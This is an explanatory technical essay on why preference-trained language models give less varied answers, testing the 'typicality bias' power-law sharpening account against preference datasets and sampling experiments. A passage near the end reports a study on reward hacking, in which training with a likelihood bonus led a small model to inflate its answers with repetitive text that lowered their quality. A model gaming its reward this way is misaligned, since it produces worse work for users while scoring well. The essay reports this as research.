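# Undoing power-law sharpening to recover output diversity in aligned language models

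## How preference training narrows a model's answers

After training on human preferences, a language model gives fewer different answers to the same request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave such a model the same request for a coffee joke five times. Each time, it told the joke that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged, though many other jokes would have fit the request equally well.

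The loss of diversity matters when a request has many good answers, as in fiction, brainstorming or simulating survey respondents. It also matters in problem solving, where people often sample a model repeatedly and keep the best attempt, which helps little if every attempt takes the same approach.

One possible explanation for the narrowing is that human raters favour typical text, and training on their preferences raises the original model's probabilities to a power greater than one. If that is right, the narrowing is a simple mathematical operation, and it may be possible to reverse it.

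### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

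π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · π(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

(All of these also depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.)

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a model that becomes only somewhat more confident in each token can repeat the same response far more often. If every token of a twenty-token joke has probability 0.8, the joke comes up about once in 87 samples. If every token has probability 0.95, it comes up more than once in every three samples.

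### What training rewards

Developers pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces the *base model*, whose distribution over responses is π_b. Because a base model continues text, it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions and preferences to produce the *aligned model*, with distribution π_a.

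Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Supervised fine-tuning comes first: more next-token training, this time on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and raters pick the better of each pair. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a number r(y). The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

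exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

The probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference in reward. Raters are equally likely to choose either response when the rewards are equal, and they choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the gap is one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to favor responses with high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

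Reward alone would be a bad target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would then be to put all probability on the single highest-reward response, and that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. So RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

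E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_b)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_b(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given departure from π_b.

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof, which follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), takes a few lines. Let f(y) = π_b(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of f(y) over all responses, so that f/Z is a proper probability distribution. Substituting r(y) = β · log(f(y)/π_b(y)) into the objective gives

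−β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/f(y)) = −β · KL(π ‖ f/Z) + β · log Z

The last term does not depend on π. The divergence cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals f/Z. The optimum is therefore

π_a(y) = π_b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For any two responses Z cancels, which makes the formula easier to read:

π_a(y₁) / π_a(y₂) = [π_b(y₁) / π_b(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

The optimal model multiplies the base model's odds of giving one response over another by a factor that depends on the gap in their rewards. The factor is exponential in the gap divided by β, so a small β turns small gaps into very large factors. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 and gives an example in which 80% of raters prefer one response to another. If the two start out equally likely and β is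 0.1, the optimal model produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 52 to 48 split among raters becomes odds of a little over 2 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01.

When the two rewards are equal, though, the factor is exactly one. If the coffee jokes were *tied responses*, meaning equally good in true quality, and the reward measured only quality, the optimal aligned model would tell them in the same proportions as the base model. So the model may repeat one joke because it is slightly better, because something other than quality affects the reward, or because real training does not follow the formula. The sharpening account assumes the second explanation.

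The third possibility deserves some weight. The penalty usually keeps the model close to the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so any narrowing from fine-tuning is already present when preference training begins. A real network also only approximates the optimum. And some recent recipes drop the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, has none.

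Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π_a(y)/π_b(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z again and gives the probability of each rater's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can fit this directly as a classification problem. The formula therefore applies to both methods, at least in theory.

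### Token temperature

The person sampling from a model also has some control over variety. *Token temperature*, T, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model has three candidates for the next token after "Why did the":

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 65.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
| espresso | 23.7% | 30% | 32.2% |
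| latte | 10.5% | 20% | 26.3% |

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely token. T = 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which shifts probability toward less likely tokens. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token. As T grows very large, all tokens in the vocabulary become about equally likely, including those that make no sense in context. The ranking of the tokens never changes. The sampler repeats this at every position, and the rescaling constant varies because it depends on the text so far.

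### Mode collapse and how researchers measure it

*Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few responses when many would do. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model with a similar fault. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, applied it to language models. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the trained model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, in almost the same words each time, and gave many of the tokens probabilities above 99%. When the prompt called for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002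 strongly favoured 97.

Janus first attributed this narrowing to RLHF, but later added a correction that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in this model than in the one that OpenAI did train with RLHF, so reinforcement learning is evidently not the only cause of narrow answers.

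*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) also found this narrowing. The team had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes write stories, and used another model to label details such as each story's location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the instruction-tuned versions the larger models wrote less varied stories. In the team's own training runs, supervised fine-tuning was enough to cause the narrowing, and more fine-tuning examples made it worse.

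In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of the open model Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers per question from each version at a temperature of 1 and counted distinct answers by grouping those with similar wording into clusters. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the instruct model 3.58. All ten of the instruct model's answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

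The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens and judged similarity by shared pairs of adjacent characters. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Part of that rise comes from the similarity measure, since longer texts overlap less even when they make the same point. Grouping answers by meaning instead of spelling had the opposite effect, raising the share of questions with a single cluster from 40% to 79% on the full set of 790. Results also varied by model, with the instruct versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B averaging 7.27 and 7.87 clusters on the same 200 questions.

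When a question has a known list of valid answers, cleaner measures are available. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. Four measures describe how narrow that is:

- *Coverage* is the share of valid answers that turn up in a fixed number of samples. Here it is 3 out of 50, or 6%.
- *Entropy*, −Σ p · log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms it is 0.21 here, against 3.91 for fifty equally likely states. Its exponential works as an effective number of answers, about 1.2 here against 50.
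- *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The distance from an even spread is 0.96.
- *KL divergence*, the same quantity as in the training penalty, is 3.7 from the model to the even spread. In the other direction it is infinite, because the model gives 47 states no probability at all, so the direction always needs stating.

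An even spread is only a convenient baseline. Texts mention some states far more often than others, and Zhang and colleagues compare models' answers with the frequencies in a pretraining corpus.

Jokes and stories have no such list, so researchers measure their *embedding-based diversity*. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that this score fell from 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for two aligned versions. Variety of wording held steady or rose in the same tests, so the aligned models were mostly expressing the same content in different words.

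Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that embedding scores are easy to misread. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so their similarity is high (a median of about 0.7 in their tests) even when the ideas differ. They still found clear sameness when they classified the content of 750 metaphors for time from 15 recent models without using embeddings. Of these responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The problem with embedding scores matters less in a before-and-after comparison like the one on Olmo 3, because both models answer the same prompts, but a base model's errors and digressions also count as diversity.

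## Where the sharpening exponent comes from

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that raters have a *typicality bias*, meaning that of two equally good responses, they tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns higher probability. They argue that the reward therefore depends on typicality as well as quality. If it measured only quality, equally good responses would keep their base-model proportions after training.

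### The derivation

The argument begins by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_b(y)

Here r_true(y) is the true quality of the response. The *typicality weight* α is the reward a response gains per unit of base-model log-probability. With natural logarithms, a response twice as likely as another gets 0.69 · α more reward. Log-probability is a reasonable measure of typicality because pretraining teaches the base model to give high probability to the kind of text that people commonly write. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing responses.)

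They then assume that training reaches the optimum, π_b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Putting the two-part reward into that formula gives

π_a(y) ∝ π_b(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_b(y))

where ∝ means equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since exp(c · log p) is just p to the power c, the last factor is π_b(y) to the power α/β. It combines with the π_b(y) at the front:

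π_a(y) ∝ π_b(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

This γ is the *sharpening exponent*. The 1 comes from the KL penalty, which holds the model close to π_b, and α/β comes from the raters. If raters don't care about typicality, α is zero, γ is 1, and the model changes only where quality differs. Any positive α pushes γ above 1. A small β makes this effect larger and also turns small gaps in quality into very large odds.

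Among responses with the same r_true, the reward factor cancels and only π_b(y)^γ remains. The aligned model therefore produces these responses in proportion to their base probabilities raised to the power γ.

A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their bias, and better optimisation will bring out more of it, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference data rather than the training algorithm.

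### Three jokes of equal quality

Suppose a base model tells three equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The table shows how often the aligned model tells each joke, as a share of the times it tells any of the three.

| Joke | Base probability | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 0.3% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 88.0% |
| The espresso that is a good shot | 0.2% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 11.6% |
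| The cold brew on a gap year | 0.1% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 0.4% |

The odds of the first joke over the third are 3 to 1 in the base model, 9 to 1 when γ is 2, and 243 to 1 when γ is 5. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.7 to 2.3 and then to 1.5. If γ keeps growing, the model eventually tells only the joke that was most likely in the base model, even though raters think the other two are just as good.

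Zhang and colleagues note that the jokes need only be approximately equal in quality, but when β is small, they must be very close. With β at 0.1, a γ of 5 corresponds to an α of 0.4, and the first joke's typicality gives it 0.4 · log(3/2) = 0.16 more reward than the second. If the second joke is better by that amount, the two effects cancel and the pair goes back to its base odds of 3 to 2. Between two equally typical jokes, a quality gap of 0.16 would make raters choose the better one only 54% of the time. So the account applies best when raters have almost no reason besides typicality to choose between responses.

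### The evidence from preference data

Zhang and colleagues give several psychological reasons to expect a typicality bias. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them (the mere-exposure effect), and things that come to mind easily seem more likely (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and of higher quality. According to schema congruity theory, people also think less critically about information that fits their existing mental models. All of these could plausibly affect how someone rates a chatbot's answers, but they can't be used to work out the size of α, which has to come from preference data.

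The main test uses the *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). An in-house Nvidia model wrote up to four responses to each prompt, and about 200 human annotators in the United States scored each response separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness score.

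They fitted a Bradley–Terry regression in which α is the coefficient on the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. If α were actually zero, estimates this large would be very rare.

The effect is moderate. When two responses differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one scores higher about 59% of the time (odds of 1.42 to 1 with Llama and 1.47 to 1 with GLM). Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 same-prompt pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, and got somewhat smaller values of α, 0.46 and 0.49. The odds ratios per standard deviation were higher, at 1.80 and 1.83, because typicality varied more between responses in this larger set.

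Zhang and colleagues then looked at four more preference datasets: OpenAI's TL;DR summaries, UltraFeedback, Skywork Preference, and *HelpSteer2* (2024). Most of these have no separate correctness scores, so the researchers used a simpler measure. They took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. They did this with five base models, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

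| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Preferred response more likely |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | people | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | hybrid | 58.8–61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, which is right for most of the table, but the lowest TL;DR results fall below that range. With 2,500 pairs, sampling error is about 2 points in either direction, so the 51.6% result could well be due to chance.

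### Typical text may also be better text

In the regression, typicality predicts helpfulness when correctness scores are equal. Calling this a bias assumes that correctness is the only component of quality, which seems wrong, because a correct answer can be muddled, and muddled text is often improbable. Wang and colleagues defined coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, and its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63, second only to correctness at 0.85. To measure coherence automatically in their own model's answers, they used perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is a direct transformation of average log-probability per token, so this is essentially the same measure that the regression uses for typicality.

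HelpSteer's annotators also scored coherence and verbosity, so adding those scores to the regression would show how much of α remains. This check wouldn't be conclusive, because people agree only moderately about coherence. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was 0.43 for coherence even after quality filtering, compared with 0.79 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the coherence score is so noisy, the adjusted estimate of α would still include some real differences in clarity.

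Matching on correctness is also imperfect, since two responses that both score 3 out of 4 may not be equally correct. If the more correct one tends to be more likely under the base model, the regression will count the effect of correctness as typicality bias. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that log-probability often correlates with correctness, but that the strength and direction of the correlation depend on the dataset. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the correlation for base models was negative and often large. Imperfect matching could therefore inflate α on some kinds of prompt and shrink it on others.

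The four further datasets are weaker evidence because their pairs are not matched, so the preferred response may simply be better. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, ran much the same count on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Qwen2.5 base models gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability in 61% of pairs at 0.5 billion parameters and 73% at 7 billion. Agreement was high on code, where many preferences presumably depend on whether the program works, and lower on refusals and safety. Zhang and colleagues also report higher rates for larger models. This may be because larger models are better at measuring what is typical, but they are also better at telling good answers from bad ones, and a simple count can't separate the two explanations.

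*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected annotators' written reasons for preferring one response to another and had a language model classify them. About 90% mentioned something close to the HelpSteer attributes, and only 5.9% mentioned style. This is weak evidence against a typicality bias. The guidelines told annotators to focus on substance, and someone who finds an answer more convincing because it reads easily will probably describe it as clearer or more helpful.

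The psychological explanation also doesn't directly apply to UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and Skywork is only partly human-rated. This doesn't affect the derivation, since a typicality preference in the data has the same effect whatever its source. But the psychological explanation depends on evidence from the datasets that people rated, and those include TL;DR, where the effect is weakest.

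*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that they systematically reward or penalise text for resembling the style of particular language models. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced simpler biases, such as those about length, but this one was hard to reduce this way. A response can therefore score higher or lower for being close to some model's distribution. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared rankings of single-token answers and found "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" near the top for Gemma base models but not for the reward models it studied. Base-model probability is not the main thing that reward models measure, although the formula only requires it to be part of the reward.

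There is fairly good evidence that preferences lean towards likely text, but weaker evidence that this lean is a bias. The aligned model's probabilities are the same either way. If raters prefer typical jokes because they are clearer, training will favour those jokes by the same factor as it would if the raters were biased. But then the jokes were never equally good, and restoring the base proportions would bring back the less clear ones.

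### Whether training reaches the optimum

The second assumption, that training arrives at the formula's optimum, has problems too. Since the usual penalty measures distance from the fine-tuned model's distribution, π_s, the same substitution gives

π_a(y) ∝ π_s(y) · π_b(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

This is a power of π_b only if fine-tuning did not change the relative probabilities of tied responses. Supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Typicality bias is therefore unlikely to be the only influence on an aligned model's diversity.

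Preference training can also fail while its loss looks normal. *ECHO* (2026) describes runs in which the model's internal states shifted by nearly the same vector for preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends mostly on the gap between the two, which looked normal even as the underlying log-probabilities fell by tens of nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, or a factor of about 2.7). In one model, greedy sampling, which always takes the likeliest token, gave degenerate output on all 60 held-out prompts. Subtracting half of the logit bias produced by the shift left none of the outputs degenerate. The formula for γ has no term for this extreme kind of failure.

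Developers also choose very different values of β. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used 0.001 for their main experiments, a tenth of the low end of the usual range, and tried values from 0 to 0.05. A value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimum exactly as dividing β by ten would. An α from a Bradley–Terry fit can therefore be combined only with a β that applies to rewards on the same scale.

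Without a penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, β is zero and γ has no finite value. The optimum is then the single highest-reward response, or the most typical one if several tie. A real training run stops short of that optimum, and the formula can't predict where.

### Per token or per response

The most serious difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but in the formula α multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. They don't convert between the two in their preprint's derivation. They use the same fit and formula in the main text of their ICLR submission.

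The difference is a factor of L, the number of tokens in the response. If the reward depends on the average, it contains (α/L) · log π_b(y), and for responses of the same length the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α/(βL)

The table compares the two readings for α = 0.57. Its values are calculated from the HelpSteer estimate and are not results that Zhang and colleagues report.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
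|---|---|---|
| α inserted directly | 6.7 | 58 |
| Average, 10 tokens | 1.57 | 6.7 |
| Average, 50 tokens | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| Average, 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |

HelpSteer's numbers rule out direct insertion. An odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation and an α of 0.57 imply that one standard deviation is about 0.6 nats per token. HelpSteer responses average 497 characters, or roughly 110 tokens, so a difference of one standard deviation between two responses of that length amounts to about 68 nats in total. If each nat added 0.57 to the reward, the reward gap would be about 39, and the odds of the more typical response winning would be more than ten quadrillion to one, compared with the actual odds of 1.42 to 1.

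The two readings give very different results. If the three jokes are each 20 tokens long and β is 0.1, direct insertion gives the most typical joke 94% of the three jokes' combined probability, and five requests in a row would all produce it 72% of the time. If the reward depends on the average, γ is 1.29 and that joke's share is 54%, compared with 50% in the base model. Five in a row would then happen about 5% of the time, so at this value of β, the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured is too weak to explain a model that tells the same joke every time. The bias could explain it if β were much smaller or if the base model already strongly favoured one joke.

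Even with an exponent near 1, the bias can have a visible effect on long responses, because their total log-probabilities differ so much. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a response by about 33 relative to one that is one standard deviation less typical, whatever their length. That could easily push a model towards more conventional writing. But there are many ways to write 200 conventional tokens, and a general preference for conventional text doesn't select just one of them.

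Averaging also means that no single exponent describes the result when responses differ in length. Suppose two tied responses each have a total log-probability of −20, but one has 10 tokens and the other has 20. Raising π_b to any power would leave them equally likely. But their per-token averages are −2 and −1, so the longer response gets 0.57 more reward, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model produces it about 300 times as often as the shorter one.

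An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests what happens when training optimizes an average of this kind. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy checkable instructions, such as including exactly five numbers in an answer. In one version, they added a bonus based on the response's average per-token likelihood under a copy of the model from before this training. Average response length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Much of the new text was repetition, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. An AI judge's rating of the answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Training without the bonus also lowered the rating, to 2.16, but it made responses shorter, so the bonus evidently caused the added length and repetition.

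The scoring model there was not a base model, and the bonus was the exponential of the average log-probability, so this is not a direct test of the formula. But it raises doubt about extending the reward equation beyond the responses that raters saw. Raters may prefer the more predictable of two sensible answers, but that doesn't mean they would like a page of repeated phrases, which is even more predictable. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the analysis of tied responses to meaningful ones, since a well-trained model is unlikely to produce nonsense.

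Refitting α on total log-probability would put it in the units the formula requires, but length would dominate the fit. Longer responses nearly always have lower total log-probability, and HelpSteer's raters mildly preferred more detailed answers (verbosity and helpfulness correlate at 0.26), so the estimate could even be negative. Comparing only responses of nearly equal length would avoid this. Repeating the comparison at several lengths would then show whether α per unit of total log-probability stays constant, as a single exponent requires, or shrinks in proportion to length.

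## Whether one exponent describes real aligned models

Among tied responses, only π_b(y)^γ remains of the formula. Written as log-odds, it becomes

log(π_a(y₁) / π_a(y₂)) = γ · log(π_b(y₁) / π_b(y₂))

So the aligned model should rank tied responses in the same order as the base model, and the log-odds between any two of them should grow by the same factor γ. Two responses that are equally likely under the base model should stay equally likely, since 1-to-1 odds raised to any power are still 1 to 1.

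A single pair of responses is a weak test of whether one exponent fits, because some positive γ fits any pair that the aligned model ranks in the same order as the base model. A real test is whether one γ fits three or more tied responses, or several prompts. The formula gives no reason for γ to vary between prompts, because α and β are constants of the training run. Answers of one or two tokens are the most useful, because the difference between per-token and per-response typicality hardly matters for them.

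### Coins and random numbers

When someone asks for a random choice, every permitted answer is equally good. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 requests for a coin flip and 200 for a random whole number from 1 to 100. The model answered "heads" to 85% of the coin-flip requests and 42 to 78% of the number requests.

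A power law can produce 85% heads from a small preference in the base model, though not from the exact tie expected of a fair coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model calls heads 55% of the time. At γ = 10, odds of 55 to 45 become 7.4 to 1, and the aligned model calls heads about 88% of the time. Suppose also that the base model gives 42 three times the share of each other number, or about 3% against 1% (again invented). A γ of about 5.3 then produces 42 in 78% of requests. At that exponent, a base share of about 58% for heads would give the coin result, so one exponent could account for both results. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders can't check either share.

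The real base distribution would have to be less even than this. If the other 99 numbers were equally likely, the 45 answers that weren't 42 would have included about 36 different numbers, but they included only 14. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of requests. Several mildly favoured numbers in the base model would explain both results.

Jang and colleagues also stated a distribution in the prompt and asked for one draw from it. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. Sharpening a base model that roughly followed the instruction would produce this pattern.

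If GPT-4o's base model matched each target distribution exactly, the results imply different exponents. On a 50/30/20 split, GPT-4o chose the top option 98% of the time, which implies a γ of about 7.7. On a 40/30/15/10/5 split, it chose the top option every time, which implies a γ of at least 14. Estimates from token probabilities are even further apart, at about 7 and above 55. On an even split between 1 and 5, it always answered 1, which no exponent can produce from equal probabilities. A single exponent can fit all these results only if the base model missed the targets in the right directions. That is possible, since the open base models in the same study missed theirs.

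The most frequent number also varies between models. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time, Llama 3.3 70B returned 53 in 89% of calls, and GPT-5.4 returned its most frequent number, 73, in 11%. Under power-law sharpening, each model's most frequent number must already be the most likely number in its own base model.

In the one case where the base model's preference is on record, Janus found that davinci slightly preferred the number 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. No positive exponent can produce this change of order. OpenAI didn't use RLHF on text-davinci-002, but according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, its training method did use the same human feedback data. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* also reports some RLHF models with higher entropy than their base models, whereas a typicality bias can only push γ above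 1, which would lower entropy.

### Base and tuned versions compared

Jang and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning. They stated five target distributions: an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven five-way splits. For each target, they drew 200 answers and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target.

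| Model | Mean distance, base | Mean distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering in every family. All three base models also sampled poorly on both uneven five-way splits. Mistral's result matters most for the typicality account because the model's sampling got much worse even though its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF.

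The Llama pair allows a rough check on the exponent. On the fair coin, the distances were 0.05 for the base model and 0.41 for the tuned one, so they gave their favoured sides about 55% and 91%. If both models favoured the same side, γ is about 11.5. On the 70/30 choice, the tuned model was closer to the target, at 0.02 against 0.15 for the base model. If the base model gave the first option 55%, γ is between 3.8 and 4.7. If it gave that option 85%, training flattened the odds and γ is below 1.

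A single exponent seems not to fit here, but 200 draws are too few to be sure. The measured share is 55%, but the true share could easily be 62%, which would lower the coin's exponent to about 5.

Three further experiments narrow down the cause. The first compared the checkpoints released after each training stage of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Mean distance from the targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. About two fifths of the total rise therefore came before preference training started. Typicality bias could explain that part only if it had also influenced the choice of fine-tuning examples. Each stage builds on the previous one, so these numbers don't show what DPO alone would have done to the base model.

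The second experiment controlled for the amount of training. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and is trained on trillions of additional tokens that aren't instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, so more training alone is not enough to cause the collapse.

In the third, Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the update, then added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the mean distance rose from 0.198 with none of the update to 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range. For the fine-tuning stage of OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.236 with none of the update to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125%. The first quarter of the update made no difference.

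This last experiment used the same prompt for every version. The main comparison instead gave the base models three worked examples and the tuned models a chat template with no examples. With the base-style prompt, the fully tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 instead of 0.540, so the prompt format accounts for roughly a quarter of its gap. The format made almost no difference for OLMo-2 after fine-tuning.

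These results firmly link the narrowing to instruction tuning and its later stages. They are much weaker evidence about the exponent, because they measure distance from a stated target rather than sharpness relative to the base model. A model can move away from the target by sharpening, by changing which output is most likely, or by failing to follow the instruction.

### Majority preferences

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself, with no role for typicality. If a share p of raters prefers a response y, the optimal model gives it probability proportional to π_b(y) · p^(1/β). Here π_b is the starting model, and the exponent applies to the raters' votes. At β = 0.1, the 4 to 1 odds of an 80/20 split become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, which gives their figure of 99.9999%.

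In their example, 55% of people say the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, and 20% say it is education and training. If the starting model has no preference between the two, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the first answer about 25,000 times as often as the second. Fewer people hold the second view, but it is neither worse nor less typical than the first.

This mechanism can also produce the coin result when the base model gives heads and tails equal probability. At β = 0.1, raters would need to prefer "heads" only 54% of the time for the aligned model to choose it 85% of the time. For 42, the figure is 64%. At β = 0.01, both figures fall below 52%. Preferences that slight could have many sources, including noise in the reward model.

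Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same process would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all of the time, even if raters have no strong preference. Their formula supports this only when β is very small. If raters are split exactly 50/50, majority amplification leaves the base odds unchanged at any β, however typical one of the responses is. A typicality bias would instead make raters prefer the more typical response, so they would not be evenly split.

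Minority answers can also disappear because the starting model hardly ever gives them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse and show it can happen even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Suppose the starting model favours one response by 10,000 to 1 and raters prefer the other by 3 to 1. At β = 1, the reward only divides the starting odds by 3, so even without sharpening (γ = 1), the aligned model favours the first response by about 3,300 to 1.

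Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length.

I would expect this to matter less at the values of β that developers normally use.

At β = 0.1, the raters' 3 to 1 preference becomes 59,000 to 1 and outweighs the starting model's preference. A large difference in probability between two long texts is also weak evidence of lost variety, because the model can still spread its probability over thousands of wordings of both ideas.

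### Fine-tuning data and chat templates

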